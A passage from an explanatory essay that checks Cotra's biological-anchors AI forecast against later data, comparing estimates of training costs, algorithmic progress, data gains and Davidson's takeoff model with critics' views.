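| Short horizon | 1e31 | $6–14 trillion | Nobody |
| Genome | 3e33 | $2–4 quadrillion | Nobody |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | $20–40 quadrillion | Nobody |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | $60–140 quintillion | Nobody |
| Evolution | 1e41 | $60–140 sextillion | Nobody |

Thousands of organisations could now afford a training run at the raw lifetime figure, which strengthens Cotra's efficient-markets argument at that scale. A researcher with an unusual idea could also test it with that much compute without the backing of a large company, provided the idea ran efficiently on existing chips.

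States hardly appear in the table because only a narrow range of runs would be affordable for a state but not for a company. The limit for the richest companies is around 1e29 FLOP, which would cost $60 billion to $140 billion in chip time. A run of 1e30 FLOP would cost ten times as much, and finishing it within nine months would first require building $2 trillion to $4 trillion worth of data centres. The American federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so it could conceivably build them over several years, alone or with allies. None of the medians lies between 1e29 and 1e30 FLOP, although the lower part of the short-horizon distribution does.

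The rental price is no longer realistic at 1e31 FLOP, because it depends on other customers paying for the chips before and after the run. A nine-month run would need 750 million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $37 trillion at New Carlisle's price, while the whole industry's capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Buying so many chips at once would also drive up their price. A training run at the genome anchor would cost more than 15 times what the world economy produces in a year, and one at the medium-horizon anchor over 150 times.

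Cheaper chips would make some of these runs affordable. If performance per dollar kept improving by 49 percent a year, the cost of 1e31 FLOP would fall from about $10 trillion at Grok 4's price per FLOP to $100 billion in about 2037. The cost would fall to that level in about 2051 for the genome anchor, 2057 for the medium-horizon anchor and 2077 for the long-horizon anchor. The later dates depend on chips improving for decades at the pace of the past three years, and all the dates depend on developers continuing to use the algorithms of 2020.

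## How fast training algorithms have improved

The compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling as researchers improve their methods. Estimates of the rate range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, and forecasts depend heavily on which is right. Better algorithms alone would close the 20,000-fold gap between Grok 4's training compute and Cotra's short-horizon median in 22 years at the lowest rate, nine years at threefold a year and about two and a half years at the highest.

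Researchers measure the rate of improvement in two ways. Some retrain small models with old and new methods and compare the compute each needs, which shows what caused a gain. Others collect data on models that companies have released and fit a trend to the data. The trend covers the large models that matter most to forecasters, but developers change many things from one model to the next, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

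### Taking a modern model apart

Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much training compute it took to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, which means it halved about every 15 months. Epoch AI's later *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributed about 45 percent of the progress in image classification to more compute, 45 percent to better algorithms and 10 percent to more data.

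Language models seemed to have improved faster. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published models that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced that gain.

The researchers started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A component's compute-equivalent gain is the compute needed without it divided by the compute needed with it.

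| Newer method | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which sets the step size separately for each parameter | Plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale signals | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
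| Newer schedules for shrinking the steps during training | Older schedules | under 1.05 |
| Mixture of experts | Using every parameter on every token | about 2, from other papers |

Most of these gains are small, and they don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with older versions of four components. If the separate gains multiplied, it would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. (Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7.) They suggest that removing one part does extra damage when the other parts suit it, much as a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

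The whole change from the LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, cut training compute 7.9-fold at this small scale. Allowances for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) raise the saving to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with scale

Inventions that are worth more in larger runs could supply the missing factor. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

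loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α describes how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the loss. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the newer components save about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested. The LSTM's exponent is lower, so it falls further behind as training runs get larger. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 1e15 FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3e16 FLOP. At these exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies this ratio by about 2.4.

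The other gain that grows with scale came from correcting a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 for dividing a bigger compute budget between a larger model and more data. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times the data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally, which means about tenfold each in this case. Their rule is called the Chinchilla rule, after their model. At 1e20 FLOP the two rules perform almost equally well. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by 3.7-fold for a run of 1.3e22 FLOP, about 7-fold at 1e23 and about 60-fold at GPT-4's 2e25. These figures assume that developers would otherwise have followed the older rule, and it isn't clear how many did.

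At 1.3e22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use as the budget of a notable model in 2023, the gains since the LSTM are:

352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

Their unrounded total is a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 percent of it. The 22,000-fold figure is 6.5 times as large, and better data or many small inventions might explain the difference. At 1e16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues expect from a decade of chip improvements.

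The 3,360 estimate is far less certain than the experimental results behind it, because it extends the LSTM's curve across about five powers of ten. The experiments took three days on eight V100s, Nvidia chips two generations older than the H100. Even if the curves stay fixed where there are data, making the difference between the exponents 25 percent smaller lowers the total to 485, and making it 25 percent larger raises the total to 35,860. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. The main finding, that the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain, is more robust, since it held in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

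Mixture of experts may be another gain that depends on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one estimate of a 7-fold saving at 1e22 FLOP and another of a 20-fold saving at 1e20 FLOP. The estimates differ in size, but in both the saving grows with compute.

### One invention counted every year

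An average annual rate of improvement can be very misleading when gains depend on scale. Suppose a method invented in 2020 reduces the compute needed 2-fold for a training run of 1e22 FLOP and 20-fold for a run of 1e26. Over the next five years, the largest runs grow steadily from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP, and nobody invents anything else.

| Date | Largest run | Saving compared with the old method |
|---|---|---|
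| Start of 2020 | 1e22 FLOP | 2-fold |
| Mid-2022 | 1e24 FLOP | 6.3-fold |
| Start of 2025 | 1e26 FLOP | 20-fold |

Developers in 2025 are using the same algorithm as in 2020, but an analyst who compares the largest models with the old method will see the saving grow tenfold over those five years and report algorithmic progress of 1.6-fold a year.

The average doesn't describe the saving for a university that still trains models with 1e22 FLOP, which was 2-fold in 2020 and is still 2-fold in 2025. It also fails as a forecast, because if the largest runs stop growing at 1e26 FLOP, the saving will stay at 20-fold, whereas extrapolating the average gives 200-fold by 2030. And if companies had bought chips faster and reached 1e26 FLOP in half the time, the analyst would have reported progress of 2.5-fold a year, even with no additional ideas.

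Steven Byrnes uses a similar example in his essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) and argues that Ho and Besiroglu's 2024 estimate is mostly an artefact of this kind.

Forethought estimates from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew, doubling about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 1e18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the original switch to Transformers.

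Whether algorithms appear to improve at all can depend on what they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary Transformers of equal size, these models have a constant twofold advantage, so their rate of improvement is zero.

### Reproducing GPT-2

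Enthusiasts try to reproduce GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as cheaply or as quickly as they can, and their results are a public record of progress at small scale. In one contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, the shortest training time wins. Training time also depends on things that have little to do with learning algorithms. In 2024, for example, installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, made training 9 percent faster.

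Nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, also trains a model that matches GPT-2, as measured on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training takes three hours on eight H100s and costs $73. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI paid about $43,000 to train the original. The cost has therefore fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

Byrnes suggests how the 600 might break down:

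6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

Learning algorithms account for only a 1.26-fold improvement a year. The breakdown is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. He also guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have raised training efficiency less than tenfold in total, or about 30 percent a year.

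### Fitting a trend to released models

Ho and Besiroglu's 2024 estimate came from a statistical fit to models' training compute, performance at predicting text and publication dates. If later models perform better than earlier ones with the same compute, the difference counts as algorithmic progress. The resulting rate was 2.8-fold a year, which most writers round to three.

The fit assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms on any given date. Ho has since called that assumption clearly false in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, and he cites Parker Whitfill's argument that it could bias the rate in either direction. If the developers with the best algorithms also train the largest models, the fit attributes some of their advantage to compute and underestimates the rate. If those developers train smaller models, the fit overestimates the rate, perhaps by a factor of nine.

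Later estimates use benchmark scores, but the best models soon get nearly everything right on most benchmarks, so no single test works for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

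Here σ is an S-shaped curve that converts a number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Many of the models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, so a computer could find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all 1,324 scores at once. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

To separate compute from everything else, Ho and colleagues used a second formula:

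capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The value of k describes how much capability extra compute adds, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models that differ only in compute. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

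e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This figure depends heavily on k. The original Llama models give a rate of fivefold a year and Llama 2 gives fourfold, but Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. Including the statistical error in each family, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold. They also estimated k from all models with known compute, which lowered the rate to 2.7-fold. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so this method attributes the gains from both to compute.

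The formula also gives every algorithm the same k, which implies that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and Transformers is evidence against this. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem but had too little data to test it in detail.

### Catching up with a model that already exists

Unlike the other rates, the highest ones measure how quickly the compute needed to match some level of capability falls after one company has reached it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published an estimate of this rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

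The author took a series of score levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, the author drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the lines gives a 57-fold fall, which the title rounds to 60.

The weighted average depends heavily on one capability level, 45 points, where the compute needed to reach it falls 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 reached that level first with an enormous training run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. Algorithms obviously didn't improve that much in a week. Leaving out that level reduces the weighted average from 57-fold to 25-fold, so the median seems a better guide.

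The post also compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 40-fold in a year. The higher scores are due to reasoning, but the two base models perform about equally well without it, so reasoning doesn't explain the reduction in compute.

After considering other evidence, the author settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, replied that such widely scattered slopes were a sign of an unreliable method, which probably overstates progress. He agreed, though, that threefold a year is too low for catching up. When the two made predictions for the year to September 2026, the author's implied a 20-fold reduction and Shah's about 13-fold,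 so their views were much closer than they had seemed in the argument.

### How much of the progress is better data

All the statistical estimates count better data as algorithmic progress. If a model reaches a given score with less compute, the saving looks the same whether its developer improved the network or the training text. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, which is one reason they found smaller gains.

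Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the gains from data and from training recipes separately. They chose one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on every combination, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 1e19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and switching recipes between the same years reduced it 3.7-fold. Those gains work out to 1.51-fold a year for data and 1.24-fold a year for recipes.

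The 2019 text collection, which resembles GPT-2's training data, consists of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection draws on the whole web, and its creators filtered it with a program trained to recognise text that improves a model's performance.

As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the gains from recipe and data don't multiply. Switching both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains (12 × 3.7) would predict 44-fold. The savings in compute therefore overlap. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent because adding them together explains 88 percent of the variation in scores, and that may be true of the scores themselves.

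Ho finds it hard to explain the fast rates by network design alone. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs have a lot in common. AI companies also spend billions of dollars on data, which would be strange if data made little difference.

Patel and Han themselves raise the main objection to giving data most of the credit, which is that new methods made much larger training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and communication between chips slows the run. Much of the research on model design has gone into solving these problems. A comparison at 1e19 FLOP doesn't capture most of this work because these problems seldom arise in such small runs. The same research made the data usable, because a developer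 can't train on trillions of tokens if the run keeps failing.

Data quality may also matter less in large models, which can take in a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Small models have less capacity, so their text has to be chosen more carefully. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped with little compute but became counterproductive with enough of it. On the other hand, Patel and Han did not test text written by experts or by other AI models, which leading developers pay for and use widely. Their experiment is good evidence that data mattered more than recipes in small models, but it doesn't show how much each contributes at 1e26 FLOP.

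### Distillation, benchmarks and reasoning

A developer can train a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's BERT and used 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation therefore makes it possible to catch up with an existing model using much less compute, but it does little to help developers build the first model at a new level of performance.

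MIRI's estimate includes distilled models, which is reasonable for a measure of catching up. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main estimate, but including them only lowered the rate from sixfold to fivefold. This suggests that distillation doesn't fully explain the improvement. However, developers often don't say whether they used distillation, so the main estimate probably still included some distilled models.

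Benchmarks also favour newer models, because developers increasingly train on material that resembles the tests and some test questions end up in the training data. The index in MIRI's estimate also includes tasks in which a model operates software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do two years earlier. Part of the measured saving therefore comes from better preparation for particular tests. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of the fast rates, because models generalise to some extent beyond what they were trained on.

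Reasoning methods affect the recent estimates most. Epoch AI estimates that they save about tenfold in pre-training compute, which would by itself multiply any yearly rate measured over two years by 3.2. Nobody knows whether another jump of that size will follow. Reasoning also shifts some compute from training to use. MIRI's estimate uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting but doesn't count the extra compute the model uses to answer. It also leaves out most post-training compute, though its author believes this was under a tenth of pre-training compute for most of the models.

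Developers' own figures may also include engineering improvements. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its utilisation falls from 60 to 40 percent because the larger cluster is harder to run. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60 percent, making the cluster 1.5 times as productive. An outsider who sees utilisation unchanged will already have counted the new chips at 60 percent utilisation, so adding the 1.5 as algorithmic progress counts the same improvement twice.

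### Choosing a rate

| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, recipes only | Small models trained on the same data | 2019–2025 | 1.24-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fixed compute | LSTM and modern Transformer at 1e16 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han, recipes and data | Small models at up to 1e19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute needed to match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
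| Gundlach and colleagues, growing compute | The same designs as runs grow to 1.3e22 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and Besiroglu's 2024 estimate | Published language models | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models, without known distillation | Data to 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Cheapest model to reach a given score | 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

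The catch-up rate is useful for estimating how soon other developers could follow the first one to build AGI. It is the wrong rate for estimating when someone will first build AGI, because a developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from and can't know in advance that a new level is within reach.

The effective-compute formula depends on the rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier, which nobody has measured well. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, though he says his guess might change from day to day. Threefold to tenfold a year seems reasonable for a leading developer whose training runs are still growing, but the upper half of that range depends on gains from reasoning and data that may not continue at the same pace.

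The retraining experiments support a much lower rate for a developer whose compute stays fixed, between 1.2-fold and 2-fold a year. They didn't test reasoning, synthetic data or training runs close to modern scale, so the true rate could be higher when compute is fixed but large.

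## The 2020 forecast checked against later data

Cotra's anchors are amounts of compute, not dates. To get dates, she projected how much compute the largest project could afford in each year from 2025 to 2100, and how far better algorithms would have lowered the requirement by then. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, the 2022 guide to her report, gives the three trends she used:

- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP.
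- The price of compute halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude.
- Better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

Spending therefore grows 1.41-fold a year, compute per dollar 1.32-fold, and algorithmic efficiency between 1.26-fold and 1.41-fold. Together they make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year.

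Cotra assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025 at 4e17 FLOP per dollar, or 4e26 FLOP in total. Five years of algorithmic progress would make that equivalent to about 1.6e27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Effective compute would then reach the short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP in about 2035, the medium-horizon median of 3e34 in about 2044 and the long-horizon median of 1e38 in the late 2050s. These dates are rough and ignore the limits she placed on algorithmic progress.

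Cotra combined the trends with her full distribution and got a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and about 78 percent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. She thought the model overestimated the chance of arrival by the early dates, because regulation or some other obstacle might intervene, and underestimated the chance by the later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

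### The input she studied least

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's admission that she had done "very little research" into how fast algorithms improve. She had given this input less time than any of the model's other three main parts.

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study. They also reported a similar pace for commercial optimisation software, whose time to solve a standard set of problems halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Cotra knew of one other systematic study, Grace's 2013 survey of six fields. She didn't examine it in detail, but Paul Christiano told her it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

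She then chose a slower rate than most of this evidence suggested, because researchers can test improvements directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement before its total compute requirement halved. She expected many readers to disagree, and some to adjust the rate upward instead.

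Starting from the AlexNet estimate contributed more to the forecast's error than Cotra's downward adjustment of it. Over five years, her adjusted rate of about 1.3-fold a year gives a 4-fold gain, and the unadjusted AlexNet rate gives 13-fold. The usual estimate for language models, threefold a year, gives 243-fold. Alexander attributes the difference to matching AlexNet being an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains. That may be part of the reason, but the language-model estimates also include better data and efficiency gains that appear only in larger training runs, so they measure something broader than Hernandez and Brown did.

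### Davidson's model and Crox's review

In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's framework in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Like Cotra, he used effective compute, and he assumed that developers would reach AGI by improving and scaling up present methods rather than by finding a new paradigm. His main addition was a feedback loop in which algorithms and chips improve faster, and investors spend more, as AI takes over more research tasks. The report defines AGI as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Davidson set the compute requirement the same way Cotra did, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and his central value was 1e36 effective FLOP.

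John Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data in his 2025 review, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*. Alexander used the review to explain what went wrong with Cotra's forecast as well, but the two give different growth rates:

| Growth per year | Forecast (Crox) | Measured (Crox) | Forecast (Alexander) | Measured (Alexander) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 1.9-fold | 4-fold to 5-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
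| Algorithms | 1.2-fold | 3-fold | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.5-fold | 12-fold | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Crox gives only the total for the forecast, but his list of Davidson's settings implies approximate values for the two components. Alexander's 2.8 is his total divided by the algorithmic rate.

Alexander concludes that the forecast's largest error by far was in algorithmic progress. On his numbers, the forecast rate was too low by a factor of 2.3 for algorithms and only 1.3 for compute. On Crox's numbers, both rates were too low by a factor of about 2.4, so the two errors were about the same size.

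Cotra's yearly rates apply from 2025 onwards, because she expected compute to grow rapidly before 2025 and more slowly after it. Measurements from before 2025 therefore can't refute those rates, but they can test her starting point. She assumed 4e26 FLOP for the largest training run of 2025, and Grok 4 took about 5e26. Grok 4 cost half as much as she assumed, but each dollar bought 2.5 times as much compute as she expected, so the two errors nearly cancelled. Up to 2025, Cotra was about right on compute, and nearly all of her error was in algorithms. This supports Alexander's conclusion better than his own comparison does.

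Rerunning the rough calculation for the medium-horizon median shows how much the error matters:

| Inputs | Year in which 3e34 effective FLOP becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| Cotra's own | about 2044 |
| Compute grows 3.6-fold a year after 2025 | about 2036 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year from 2020 | about 2032 |
| Both changes | about 2030 |

Alexander says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones, and the third row is consistent with this. But the result in that row requires algorithms to become more than 500,000 times as efficient between 2020 and 2032. The result in the last row requires a gain of about 60,000-fold by 2030, and continued growth in compute at a pace that chip production and power may not allow. The second and fourth rows also leave out Cotra's ceiling on spending.

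### How Davidson's model got to 2030

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. In the review, those numbers move full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from Crox also cutting the compute requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOP, a correction Alexander doesn't mention.

He began with the best models of late 2024. Llama 3.1 405B had used about 3e25 FLOP, equivalent to about 5e26 after adjusting for threefold yearly progress since 2022, the base year of Davidson's model. He put OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at around 1e27, using its price to customers as a clue to its size. He estimated that such systems could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, weighted by economic value. Davidson's model has a gap of about six orders of magnitude between automating 1 percent of tasks and automating all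 of them. If systems at 1e27 have already reached 2.5 percent, full automation needs only about 2e32.

The lower requirement alone moves the date from 2040 to 2032, and both changes together move it to late 2028. Crox then built three scenarios outside the model, two of them with slower growth, to reach his headline figure of about 2030. Full automation arrives in about 2035 in his conservative scenario and by the end of 2026 in his aggressive one, which has almost certainly proved wrong.

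His second correction is much less secure than the first. Crox supports the 2.5 percent figure with METR's test of research engineering, in which late-2024 models scored about as well as human researchers did with four hours of work. He takes 1 to 10 percent as the plausible range and acknowledges that 0.25 or 15 percent would change the result substantially. The correction also replaces Cotra's biological estimate with a judgment about how useful existing models are, so the 2030 date is not simply the result of her framework with better data.

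### What Grok 4 is worth in 2020 operations

Cotra's requirements assume 2020 algorithms, so comparing them directly with the 5e26 FLOP of a 2025 model understates the model. The simplest correction multiplies Grok 4's compute by five years of algorithmic progress:

| Progress per year | Gain over five years | Grok 4 in 2020 terms | Compared with the short-horizon median of 1e31 |
|---|---|---|---|
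| 1.3-fold (Cotra's rate) | 3.7 | 2e27 | 1/5,000 |
| 3-fold | 243 | 1.2e29 | 1/80 |
| 4.5-fold | 1,850 | 9e29 | 1/11 |
| 6-fold | 7,800 | 4e30 | 2/5 |
| 10-fold | 100,000 | 5e31 | 5 times as large |

The 4.5-fold rate is an overall estimate in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*.

Grok 4 reaches the lowest neural-network anchor only if algorithms improved at least 7.2-fold a year for five years. That figure assumes a median of 1e31 for the anchor. Epoch AI's guide puts the median at about 1e32, and even tenfold improvement a year would leave Grok 4 at half of that. Reaching the genome anchor would take 23-fold improvement a year, and reaching the medium-horizon anchor would take 36-fold. Rates that high appear only in studies of how quickly developers catch up with an existing model. Grok 4 did pass the adjusted lifetime anchor, with twice the effective compute of its original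 median even at Cotra's own slow rate of algorithmic progress.

The larger products are hard to trust because nobody has measured sixfold or tenfold progress over all of 2020 to 2025. Those rates come mostly from 2023 onwards and include the jump from reasoning methods. Some of the measured gain also appears only when training runs grow. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* suggests that allowing for this might raise the rate by a third, to 6.3-fold, but its author is highly uncertain about the size of the adjustment.

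Multiplying Grok 4's training compute by an industry-wide gain in algorithmic efficiency may also overstate its effective compute. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as cases where the developer used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Crox warns that algorithms might not act as a multiplier on compute at all. A method that saves 99 percent of the compute on today's tests might not save 99 percent on the way to a system that can do any job.

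For a rough conversion, a threefold to sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency seems a fair range. This puts Grok 4's training compute between 1e29 and 4e30 FLOP in 2020 terms, which is far closer to the short-horizon anchor than the raw count is, but still below it.

The conversion also affects how much probability the absence of transformative AI rules out. Counted as 5e26 FLOP, Grok 4's failure to be transformative removed about a quarter of the probability remaining on the lifetime anchor. Counted as 1.2e29, it removes roughly half, and counted as 5e31, it would also remove more than half of the short-horizon distribution. Fast algorithmic progress therefore has two opposite effects on the forecast. It brings the date forward by making effective compute grow faster, but it also means that developers have already tried more effective compute without success, which is a reason to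 expect a higher requirement. Alexander's correction includes only the first effect.

### The critics' record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected Cotra's method altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that machines may achieve intelligence differently from brains, so the computation a brain uses may not limit what a different algorithm needs. He also expected a paradigm change that no multiplier on compute could represent. An engineer in 1900 couldn't have built a working aeroplane by spending more on existing designs. Yudkowsky gave few dates, though Astral Codex Ten mentions that he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

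Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner but, so far, wrong about why. He argues that capabilities have kept rising fairly predictably with effective compute, and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared. Others reply that reasoning models were such a paradigm shift, because they changed how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of training. Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold saving in pre-training suggests the truth lies between these views. The saving is large, equal to about two and a half years of growth at Cotra's rate, but the effective-compute formula can represent it like any other gain.

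The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the results of Cotra's complex model depended mostly on one or two inputs. He focused on Moore's law, the long decline in the price of computing, and briefly noted that the algorithmic forecast relied on a single paper about image classifiers. So far, the algorithmic forecast has been a bigger problem than the price of computing. The rough calculation supports his general argument. With Cotra's inputs, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by two or three years, while correcting the algorithmic rate moves it by about 12.

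Marius Hobbhahn also predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data. He objected that the model used single values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress instead of ranges, which would have widened the forecast and made early dates more probable. The forecast's width matters because Karnofsky defended the method as a way to set bounds. If AGI arrives around 2030, it will fall in the earliest tenth of Cotra's distribution, and the lower bound will have been too confident.

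Alexander's mostly favourable verdict prompted a further objection in 2026, that the method is unsound whatever the inputs. Multiplying rough guesses works when each guess is nearly right. Five guesses that are each off by about a factor of two, in random directions, usually give a product that is off by a factor of four or five. One wildly wrong guess ruins the result, and averaging it with other guesses doesn't help if the same faulty reasoning produced them all. On this view, the evolution anchor, whose total comes mostly from worms, should have made Cotra suspicious of the rest.

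Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors cancel, leaving an answer close to the medium-horizon anchor. The weighted average exponent is indeed 34.6, close to the medium-horizon median of about 34.5. But the cancellation depends on weights that Cotra chose by judgment, so it isn't independent support. According to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, the economist David Roodman had already reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism was of its "ecumenical" approach.

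The critics are right that nothing so far has confirmed the compute requirement. No one has trained a model with 3e34 effective FLOP, and a forecast of 2030 could come true for reasons unrelated to brains. It is also too early to judge the 2050 date. People who call it wrong are comparing it with newer forecasts, some of which use the same framework. Later data have, however, refuted Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress.

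Experienced forecasters at the time expected even slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave transformative AI a 3.75 percent chance by 2070. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the superforecasters' predictions about prices and spending into Cotra's model and got about 35 percent. Those two inputs alone therefore don't explain why the superforecasters' estimate was so low.

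In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. She attributed the change largely to further thought and discussion, not to events, and none of the revisions she listed was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

### A scaling law in place of the brain

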